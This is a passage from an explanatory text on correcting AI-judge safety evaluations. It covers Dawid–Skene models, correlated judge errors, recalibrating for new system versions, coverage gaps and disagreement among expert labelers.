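When experts are unavailable or no one can be sure of the right label, *latent-class models* can be used to estimate the true labels from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect judges. The best-known, the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, treats each item's true label as unknown and gives each judge its own error rates. The usual procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

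This can work with as few as three judges. Their safe and unsafe verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions. The model has seven unknowns: the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The count is correct only if the judges' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose three judges read the replies to the 200 severe cases, and each catches half of the 40 failures and raises no false alarms. If their misses are independent, all three judges flag about 5 of the failures, exactly two flag another 15, only one flags another 15, and none flags the last 5. Fitting the model to these disagreements shows that each judge misses half of the failures and that some failures escaped all three.

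Now suppose the judges miss the same 20 covert failures. They agree on every reply, all flagging 20 and passing 180. The model estimates that the judges are perfect and that the failure rate is 10 percent, half the true rate. Measures of disagreement don't reveal the error either because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, a panel that is unanimously wrong shows as little disagreement as one that is unanimously right.

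Real panels fall between these extremes, but the evidence suggests shared errors are serious. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. The panel's majority vote was 72 percent accurate, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Dawid–Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when the weights came from the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent votes.

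Some researchers have weakened the independence assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a latent-class model in which repeated judgments of the same item can be correlated. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops independence altogether, because models share training data and methods. Without that assumption, the data can only narrow the failure rate to a range.

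Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item belongs to one of a few classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality varies continuously, the model settles on the best-fitting set of classes instead of the truth, no matter how many items it is given. Harm is often a matter of degree, so a model with only "safe" and "unsafe" classes may have this problem. Even a modest random sample of expert labels on severe cases would reveal the 20 covert failures that three agreeing judges missed.

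### New systems, missing cases and divided experts

A correction can go out of date when the tested system changes. Suppose a new version of the chatbot also fails on 76 of the 2,000 cases, but on 60 severe and 16 mild ones instead of 40 and 36. The judge's accuracy within each group is unchanged, but it misses half of the severe failures. Because more of the failures are now severe, it flags only 4.1 percent of replies. Correcting with the old pooled sensitivity of 0.69 gives a failure rate of 3.2 percent. The new version therefore appears to have improved from 3.8 percent, although it fails just as often overall and 50 percent more often on severe cases. Correcting each group separately would give the right failure rate for severe cases, 30 percent.

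The judge's error rates within a group can also change, because a new system may fail in ways that are harder to notice. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw scores put Gemma behind. One judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and only 0.18 for Gemma's. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made the result worse. It put Gemma 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other, and neither confidence interval included the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated the lead at about 14 points.

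Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each tested system, and treating a clear difference between systems as a reason not to share one calibration sample. Finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. A developer who releases a new version every few months therefore needs fresh expert labels for each version.

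No formula can make up for a kind of case that is missing from the test. Weights can make 50 covert messages count as 500, but they have no effect if the test has none. Generating more cases of the same kind doesn't help either. Hou and Wang consider a survey question to which 45 percent of people would answer yes, but simulated respondents do so 50 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval contains the true figure 81 percent of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11 percent of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

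A method can also meet its coverage guarantee on average while failing for one group. In an example from Hou and Wang, intervals contain the true value 99 percent of the time for nine-tenths of the tasks and 59 percent of the time for the rest, which averages to 95 percent. In a test where one case in ten is severe, a method with 95 percent average coverage could be that unreliable on the severe cases.

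Finally, every correction adjusts the score towards the experts' labels, so when experts disagree, the corrected score depends on whose labels are used. If one clinician considers 12 percent of the replies to severe cases unsafe and another considers 28 percent unsafe, PPI will return about 12 percent with the first clinician's labels and about 28 percent with the second's, each with its own narrow interval. Lee and colleagues assume that an agreed procedure has already resolved such differences, and Feng and colleagues leave them for future work. A developer can use a majority vote, but should also publish the corrected rate under each expert's labels, because a gap like this may be larger than any error from the judge.
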